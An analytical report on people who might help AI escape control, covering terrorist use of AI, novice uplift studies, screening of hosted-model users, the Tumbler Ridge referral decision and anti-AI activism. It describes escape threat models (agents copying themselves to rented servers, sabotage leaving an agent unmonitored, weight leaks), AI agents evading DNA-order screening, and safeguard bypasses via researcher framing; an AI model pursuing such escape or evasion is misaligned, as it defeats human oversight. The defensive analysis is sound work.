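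The channel belonged to the Com Network, a loose international community of mostly young people involved in cybercrime, extortion and violence. Researchers have identified 295 arrests linked to the network in 33 countries between February 2020 and May 2026. The median age at arrest was 19. The people arrested had harmed 5,375 victims, a total that includes animals and damaged buildings, and at least 22 people died.

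Many members of the Com Network seem to want harm for its own sake, and some have the computer skills to help an AI escape. But they earn status by recording what they do and showing it to one another, and their extortion depends on controlling the victim. Letting an AI loose would be a poor way to get either status or control. Arrest records can't rule out that a few would enjoy the spectacle, though, and they cover only people the police have caught.

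Cases in which AI helped with an attack are becoming more common. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases, which it links to more than 70 deaths. The death count covers attacks in which AI gave some practical help, so it doesn't show how many people would have lived without that help.

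Organised groups use AI too. Members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge researchers that they "use it a lot", for example to make their explosives more powerful. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations.

Some analysts think AI's effect on terrorism will be modest. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that it will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* points out that terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism replies that an altered open-weight model is that sort of tool.

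Both sides are discussing AI that follows instructions. If terrorists do prefer reliable tools, they have good reason to avoid an AI that might not follow their instructions.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told Pazzanese that the paper concludes the harm is likely to come from a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and that the model involved will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. By "major" he means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

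The prediction about models would be wrong only if an attack involved a closed model with good safeguards. After an attack, people would probably say that any closed model involved had poor safeguards, so the prediction can be properly tested only if everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as poor.

The prediction about harm may also distract from ordinary violence. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The Palm Springs bombing supports that argument.

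### Wanting to do harm and being able to

Many people who want to cause a disaster don't know how. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has published a comparison between such people and "vibe coders", who can't program but build apps by describing what they want to an AI. A would-be attacker might use AI to make up for missing knowledge in the same way.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and 39 four-hour sessions to work on them. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either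 group how to do the work.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI making people anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

AI did seem to help people get started. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the stage. In growing cells, the simplest of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences for a task that required specific ones.

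The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most lone attackers lack. But they were mainly students with nothing at stake, and a determined attacker might keep going for longer than eight weeks.

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Most of the models in their study were about as old as those in the laboratory trial, so the larger gain probably comes from the tasks rather than from better AI.

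Current agents can also do some of this work themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks that require software skills, leading models match or exceed human experts.

The laboratory trial is less reassuring about uncontrolled AI than about biological weapons, because renting a server, opening accounts and running an agent are all computer work that requires no laboratory skill or equipment. The theft of the Mexican records is a closer comparison, and a few relatively unskilled people carried it out. Helping a runaway system might take even less skill, since a capable agent could explain each step to the helper.

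The evidence is also going out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. One of the trial's researchers writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

The danger also doesn't rise in proportion to ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of people causing a disease outbreak would be twice as high. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense because an attacker also has to want to cause an outbreak, get the materials and avoid arrest.

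### Screening people who use hosted models

A company that hosts a model can limit misuse without asking users about their politics. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask for, check who they are, and reserve the model's strongest abilities for people the company trusts.

**Refusals** depend too much on what users say about themselves. Tech Against Terrorism sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models, one at a time, and did not try to get around refusals. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. Models complied 17% of the time when users said they wanted to cause harm, and 42% of the time when users made the same request but said they were researchers. Some models warned that a request was dangerous and then answered it anyway.

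Models' safeguards were weakest in the areas that matter most for uncontrolled AI. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning by agents and autonomous operations. Closed models weren't necessarily safer than open ones, since the two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. Tech Against Terrorism wants terrorism specialists to design more of these tests, so it has some interest in the result, but the test it used was an easy one.

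**Monitoring** can catch misuse that refusals miss, provided that the company looks more at what users' agents do than at what users say. An agent that opens accounts under false names, rents servers and copies itself to them deserves human review, regardless of its user's political views. A search for people who say that society should burn would mostly find novelists, students and people venting.

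**Identity checks** make it harder for someone to come back after a ban, but they don't help when a criminal uses an honest customer's account. Neves describes a group, Storm-2139, that used exposed login details to get into Microsoft's AI service, bypassed its safeguards and sold the access to others. Checking everyone also deters dissidents and other people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and some of them may turn to open-weight models. A company could deter fewer of them by checking only users who want an agent to run for days or control many computers.

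**Vetted access** can cut the number of users a company has to examine closely from hundreds of millions to thousands. The company can give most people a model that refuses advanced hacking or biology requests, and offer a less restricted version to hospitals, security firms and laboratories that it has checked. But someone inside an approved organisation could still misuse the model. The suspected anthrax attacker Bruce Ivins worked at a US Army laboratory, which would probably have passed any such check. Approved organisations therefore need their own limits on who can use the less restricted version, and the AI company should keep monitoring how it is used.

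### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that she also injured about 25 people.

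OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT before the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected her account and passed it to human reviewers. They found that she had broken OpenAI's rules, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for telling the police. OpenAI closed the account and contacted the police only after the shooting, as the police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

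The decision seems to have been close. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed its staff considered a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so it isn't a neutral source.

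OpenAI argued for a high threshold because frequent referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. That is a serious concern, because at a company with hundreds of millions of users, a rule that wrongly sent officers to one user in 100,000 would send them to thousands of people. But eight people died in the attack by the user OpenAI didn't report. Sam Altman has since said he is "deeply sorry" that the company didn't alert the police. Nobody can know whether a visit in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

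O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon and a date. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the same account. That is easy to claim after the shooting, but she also says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", probably before it. She doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old rule. A company that lowers its threshold for referral should review its recent bans, since it has already done most of the work of finding those users.

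OpenAI banned the shooter's ChatGPT account, but she had a second one, which the company discovered only after her name became public. Banning someone stops a company from helping them on that account, but it also stops the company from seeing whether they are getting worse. After a ban for violent content, a company could keep the record for a fixed period, watch for new accounts and have a specialist review the case again if one appears.

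OpenAI designed its threshold for people who might hurt someone, and it would be a poor fit for people who support uncontrolled AI. Edelson quotes the policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", but a user who rents servers for an escaped agent may have no victim or date in mind. Companies therefore need a separate rule for this, based on what the user has done. They should usually first call the business that owns the servers, which can switch them off within minutes. The police can then find out why the user rented them.

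### Once the weights are public

A developer has the most influence over misuse before it releases a model. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how well their safeguards resist removal, and says no open-weight laboratory has publicly shown a convincing solution. Until one does, a developer should judge each release by what the model could do without safeguards.

A developer could also host a model for a while before publishing the weights, to see how people misuse it. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, which left only eleven days to notice misuse.

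Companies that host large open-weight models for other people can limit misuse after the models are released. They can monitor requests, check customers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to require them by law to do so. A host in a country with lax rules could ignore such requirements, but most people who want to run a very large model would then have to find that host and trust it with their money.

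Defenders can also prepare for models that nobody supervises. They can use stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses in important software before an open-weight model can exploit them. They can also look for runaway agents with the methods in *Signals in the Noise*, but they must act quickly, because an agent could gather resources in hours where a human group would need weeks.

Physical attacks still require materials. In the Palm Springs case, prosecutors charged a second man with shipping the bomber large amounts of a chemical he needed. A seller who questions an odd order can stop an attack whether the buyer learned his chemistry from a closed model, an open model or a library book. But some of these checks need to improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than typical experts at evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

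Suppose a man tells the police that his brother has downloaded a model without safeguards and keeps saying that society deserves to collapse. Many harmless people do one or the other, and few of those who do both will hurt anyone. The police should ask whether the brother has threatened anybody, bought weapons or chemicals, or is paying for computers he can't explain. If none of these is true, they have little reason to go further. If he is renting servers for an agent he says he no longer controls, the police should get the hosting company to shut the servers down before looking into his politics.

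## Judging the risk from activist movements

People who have turned to violence over AI have mostly wanted to stop it, or to punish those who build and host it. There seems to be no public case of an attack meant to free an AI system. The closest case is the death threats that OpenAI staff reportedly received from users who were attached to GPT-4o, and those users wanted to save one chatbot. An activist movement can therefore contain furious people, including some who want to tear society down, and still be an unlikely place to find someone who would help an AI escape.

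### Counting the attacks

In October 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which examines the record of anti-AI violence and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

The size of that record depends heavily on the definition. For an earlier CSIS study, Byman and McCabe (2025), in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, compiled 750 attacks and plots since 1994. They counted only premeditated violence, or threats of it, by people outside government who hoped to achieve political goals by spreading fear. Recent incidents fit that definition unevenly:

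- On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". This fits well, assuming the note came from the attacker.
- On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. This fits too, if prosecutors are right about the motive.
- Within days there was also gunfire at Altman's home. It belongs in the count only if the motive was political, and people shoot at famous men's houses for many reasons.
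- On 3 April police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism. ICCT reports that he ran an Instagram account with over 200,000 followers and took his inspiration from Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1995. His alleged quarrel was with technology in general.
- US prosecutors have described a plot against the president in which data centres were one of several grievances, alongside American support for Israel, according to the Miami Herald.

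A strict count for April 2026 would give two incidents, and a generous count would give four. Numbers this small are a poor basis for identifying a trend. Byman and McCabe found that left-wing attacks in the United States outnumbered far-right ones in early 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years, but they stressed that left-wing violence had risen from a very low level. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, objected that the evidence of a surge consisted of five plots and attacks over nearly seven months.

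The same caution applies to AI, because a cluster of attacks like the one in April can occur by chance even if attacks aren't becoming more frequent. If attacks happened at random at a steady average of one a month, about 8% of months would have three or more in a Poisson model.

Other signs point to a rise, though. In September 2025 the risk consultancy RANE (2025) knew of only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. By May 2026 The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, reported more direct threats against people who promote AI, with sabotage of data centres the most common threat online. Making threats online is much easier than carrying out attacks, so threats can multiply without any change in the number of people prepared to act.

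Anti-AI attacks are also a small share of US attacks overall. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified 74 attacks and disrupted plots of all kinds in 2025. Five anti-AI incidents in a year would be about 7% of a total that size.

### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw the Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home in the early hours of 10 April. It set fire to an outside gate. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying a jug of kerosene and a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

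Investigators also found writings, allegedly his, warning that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. If he wrote them and meant them, he attacked because he wanted humanity to survive, which is close to the opposite of a destructive political motive. He could have become violent without scoring high on the Need for Chaos scale, and a search for people who want AI out of human control would have missed him.

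Police have also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell (2026) reported in June, in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, that investigators were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. A friend who knew nothing about the attack could have made the same call.

He appeared in court on 8 July, when the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more came out about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, so no court had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

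Evidence of mental illness could affect how a court judges his intent or sentences him. It wouldn't show that he was faking the fear he stated, because a person can be ill and still mean what he writes. The defence may benefit from emphasising illness, while the prosecution benefits from emphasising a list of addresses.

The Indianapolis case is simpler and less informative. Gibson attributes the shooting to his support for the data centre, and the note backs up his account. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that the allegations in both cases remain unproven and two incidents don't establish a unified movement. The alleged grievances also differ, since the Indianapolis one concerned a local data centre and the other concerned human survival.

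### How a grievance might turn violent

*Stop the Machines*, by the terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano, gives the most developed account of anti-technology extremism. He distinguishes three kinds of grievance: people may believe that technology is taking away their livelihoods, emptying their lives of meaning, or threatening humanity or nature as a whole.

These grievances become extremist when people decide that reform is impossible. Lubrano said in a talk that such extremists think technology must be dismantled, and that the only way to do it is to "accelerate its collapse" (reported in Combs, 2025, *Anti-tech extremism*). He finds this belief among insurrectionary anarchists, who see technology as a means of domination; eco-extremists, who put wild nature above human life; and eco-fascists, who combine environmentalism with racism. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism,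 and Eco-Fascism* stresses that these groups have no single ideology.

Many anti-technology extremists have a destructive political motive, since they want to tear down industrial society, but they want to get rid of AI along with it. In his 1995 manifesto, Kaczynski warned that people might come to depend on machines so completely that they would have to accept the machines' decisions. For a follower of his, an AI takeover would be the final defeat. The wish to destroy the system therefore seems to go with hostility to AI in this group, at least in what they write. But the group is small and defined by its hatred of machines, so this evidence isn't enough to show what chaos-seekers in general would want.

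An April 2026 analysis in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, which the Counter Extremism Project also cites, extends Lubrano's theory to AI. It expects violence from people well outside his three groups, because AI affects jobs, government and personal relationships all at once. Its main addition is an "accountability gap":

1. An AI system harms someone, for example by denying a benefits claim.
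2. Many people had a small part in the decision, and none of them chose to harm that person.
3. The victim can't find anyone to hold responsible through a complaint or a lawsuit.
4. The blame moves to whoever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a data centre.

People are more likely to turn to violence when they have suffered a tangible harm and think they have no legitimate way to put it right. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England from 1811, fit this pattern well. They were losing their income, most of them couldn't vote, and the law banned trade unions.

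The accountability gap explains the choice of targets in April 2026 well, but the analysis appeared after those attacks and uses them as examples, so they can't be used to test it. The explanation fits the Altman case less well than it first seems. The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama describe a future catastrophe, and he could easily have named people he held responsible for it. The analysis is explicitly theoretical and doesn't test its claims against a representative set of cases.

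### Most opponents use the law

A theory of how grievance leads to violence also has to explain why it so rarely does. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, puts the share of Americans who worry about AI at 52%, which would be about 140 million adults. If 20 of them had attacked someone over AI in the past year, that would be one in seven million.

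Opposition to data centres has become a large, mostly peaceful movement. By March 2025 Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, had counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects over about two years. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a proposed data centre in September 2025 after residents campaigned against it.

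The shooting at Gibson's home came about six months after opponents in the same city had won, which fits poorly with the idea that violence follows when lawful channels close. But someone can feel shut out even if his neighbours don't, especially if the council approved the project he cared about. A local victory also does little for a person who fears extinction. Residents can attend a planning hearing about a building, but stopping the race to build advanced AI would take laws in several countries or a treaty. The theory may therefore apply better to people who fear extinction, though the only evidence is one unproven case.

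PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for such a treaty. It organises legal demonstrations and forbids violence by protesters. Stop AI, an American group, breaks the law by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, but it has also committed itself to nonviolence. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that endangered only his own health.

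A group's official position doesn't guarantee how every member will act. In November 2025, Stop AI said that another of its founders had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their office after learning of a possible threat. The claims about the founder are Stop AI's allegations, but it made them against one of its own leaders, and it warned the police and AI companies about him. Its members had noticed a change that an outsider reading the group's website could not have seen. Activist groups may be less willing to share such warnings with a company that treats them all as enemies.

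### How a movement could help AI escape anyway

A movement that wants to stop AI could still make a loss of control more likely by accident, or because someone with other aims has joined it.

**Sabotage** is the most direct way. Burning down a data centre normally switches off any AI running there. But if the fire destroyed the computers that monitor an agent and spared those that run it, the agent would keep running unmonitored. No such case is known. In 2025 protesters in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and cut off internet access across the country (The Soufan Center, 2025), so a political crowd can destroy this kind of building. It wasn't an AI data centre, and the protests were about issues such as corruption and unemployment. AI companies can remove much of this danger by making agents stop automatically whenever monitoring stops.

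**Infiltration** of an AI company by activists is also conjecture so far, though it has happened in other industries. In 1997, British television broadcast undercover footage of staff at Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, hitting dogs. An infiltrator who hates AI would probably also want documents or footage that would embarrass the company, and would be more likely to delete a model than to free it. The danger is that a leak could include the model's weights, or that a clumsy attempt to delete the model could disable a safeguard instead.

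**A destructive fringe** has already adopted the anti-AI cause, if prosecutors are right that the plotters against the president listed data centres among their grievances. Neo-Nazi accelerationists could do the same, since burning data centres would fit their hope of social collapse. Nobody seems to have used an anti-AI group as cover for freeing an AI, but a follower of Kaczynski might try it. Kaczynski told his followers to promote stress and instability in industrial society, and one of them could decide that a runaway AI would cause plenty of both, though he would have to accept the risk of being ruled by technology he hates.

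The Zizians are a small American group whose members came partly from circles concerned with AI risk. Authorities have linked the group to the deaths of people including a landlord, a border patrol agent and the parents of one member, none of whom built AI. HSToday mentions the group as an example of anti-technology extremism, which shows how misleading such labels can be.

Violence is most likely to harm safety by making AI companies more secretive. After animal-rights extremists attacked people connected with Huntingdon Life Sciences, Britain changed its rules in 2002 so that company directors at risk of violence could keep their home addresses off the public register. Hiding an address doesn't harm anyone else. AI companies have already tightened their physical security, and AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that major ones are hiring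 counter-terrorism experts. Safety would suffer if they cited the threat as a reason to stop publishing safety results or to keep outside evaluators away, because fewer people could then spot a dangerous model. There is no good evidence that they have done this.

Violence might also weaken the case for regulating AI. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg et al., 2020) found in six experiments that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. But *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson et al., 2022) found that a faction with radical tactics could make people more sympathetic to a moderate one, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Both papers tested other causes, such as animal rights and climate change, so an attack on an AI executive could plausibly push public opinion either way. The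 second result depends on people telling the factions apart, which gives PauseAI and Stop AI a practical reason to condemn violence quickly.

### Anthropic and the activists

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose AI. The story came from an investigation by Daniel Boguslaw for the American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. His main sources were job advertisements and a podcast interview with Anthropic security managers.

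In the interview, one manager said that Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about breaking events, had given Anthropic about 60 minutes' warning that a protest would start earlier than planned. Anthropic then took its executive to the hotel by another route and through a service entrance. Another passage set out the aim of making security "predictive and preventative". Boguslaw, not the company, calls this a "pre-crime" approach.

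Anthropic's job advertisements give some support to both sides. The one for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists activism among "global threats", next to terrorism, crime and insider risk, which is a poor way to describe something that is usually legal. But the post covers threats to the organisation as a whole, and according to the advertisement, a separate team assesses individuals. For that work, Anthropic wanted an analyst to look for signs of "escalation toward violence" and for mitigating factors, as a careful threat assessor should.

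Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, but it had told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

This evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its executives and tracks some individuals it is worried about. It doesn't show that the company keeps files on people merely for opposing AI, but Anthropic's public statements in these reports don't rule that out. Anthropic could answer the most important question by publishing a rule on who can become a "person of interest" and for how long.

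The security case for some monitoring is strong. If the allegations about the list in Moreno-Gama's possession are true, AI executives and investors have reason to fear attacks at home. An employer that ignored a warning could share the blame for a death. Anthropic reported a user to police for telling its chatbot that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". The man said he had been joking. Anthropic wouldn't give the police his messages, so they couldn't judge for themselves. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says the company could have faced serious liability if it had stayed silent and a crime had followed. But he also expects AI companies to report more innocent people as public hatred of the companies grows, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

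Civil liberties groups worry most about such information reaching the state. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits governments, so a private company can generally read public posts about a protest. The police must meet a higher standard, and they may be tempted to let companies monitor posts for them.

Government agencies have also begun to watch critics of AI, according to documents that WIRED obtained. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* says that a private contractor monitored "neo-Luddite" chat groups for police intelligence centres, and that a non-profit news organisation appeared in intelligence reports for covering a data centre's effects on people in Georgia. The headline overstates these findings, because a mention in an intelligence report doesn't make someone a terrorism suspect.

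Law-abiding people may act differently when they know they might be watched. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. If the possibility of being watched keeps people from reading an encyclopedia, it will surely keep some from attending a demonstration.

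Monitoring activists could deepen the grievances it is meant to detect. Lubrano warned against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security matter in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) and again in comments on the recent attacks. He said of the official response, "Something tells me that we're not off to a great start". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar argument for giving people a say in how technology develops rather than policing their fears. If the CTC Sentinel theory is right, surveillance of lawful protesters would be especially unwise, because it would convince them that the legitimate channels are closed.

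This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it among opponents of AI. There is a firmer warning from Britain, where the police lost court cases as well as trust because of intrusive monitoring. Officers spent years undercover in environmental and left-wing groups, and some had sexual relationships with women they were spying on. In 2011 a trial of activists accused of planning to shut down a coal-fired power station collapsed after one officer's role came to light, and an appeal court then quashed the convictions of 20 others.

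An AI company can get much of the protection without keeping files on activists in general. It can keep an executive away from a demonstration by knowing the time and place, without knowing who will attend. It can open a file on someone only when they do something that suggests violence, delete it after a fixed period if nothing more happens, and have someone outside the security team check a sample of the cases. Some attackers will give no warning that a company could lawfully see, but good locks and guards at the homes of likely targets protect against them too.

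### Telling a threat from a protest

Opinions are close to useless for judging this risk. Some senior staff at AI companies share the belief attributed to Moreno-Gama, that AI may well kill everyone, and anger at data centres is even more common. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* places the important change at the point where opposition "hardens into justification for harm". But most people who say violence is justified will never commit it, so an assessor should look at targets and preparation as well as words.

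| | Usually protest | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A company, a policy, a planning application | A particular person's home, family or daily movements |
| Preparation | Permits, banners, plans to sit in a doorway | Weapons, fuel or explosives; scouting a building's guards or power supply |
| Stated intent | "Shut it down"; predictions of extinction | Telling someone about a plan to hurt people; saying goodbye; renouncing nonviolence |

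Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Campaigners sometimes demonstrate outside an executive's house, which is frightening for the family but may be legal, and many Americans own guns. Several of these signs together are stronger evidence of danger. If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, he had a list of home addresses and an incendiary weapon, and had traveled a long way. Knowing any one of his views on AI would have added little to that evidence.

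An absence of threats isn't reassuring on its own. For the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or come close to doing so, since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Many had told friends, relatives or colleagues about their plans, or written about them in a diary. Security staff who read only the angry letters sent to the company would therefore miss most would-be attackers. A fellow activist might hear about the plan, and is more likely to report it if she trusts the police to leave the rest of the group alone.

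The same signs apply to the rarer person who would use a movement to help an AI escape. He would target the monitoring or the model weights, and might prepare by renting servers or acquiring stolen login details. A protester who chains herself to the front door of a data centre is breaking the law openly, but security should talk to someone in the same crowd who asks a technician which machines run the safety monitoring and what happens if they lose power, whatever cause he claims to support.
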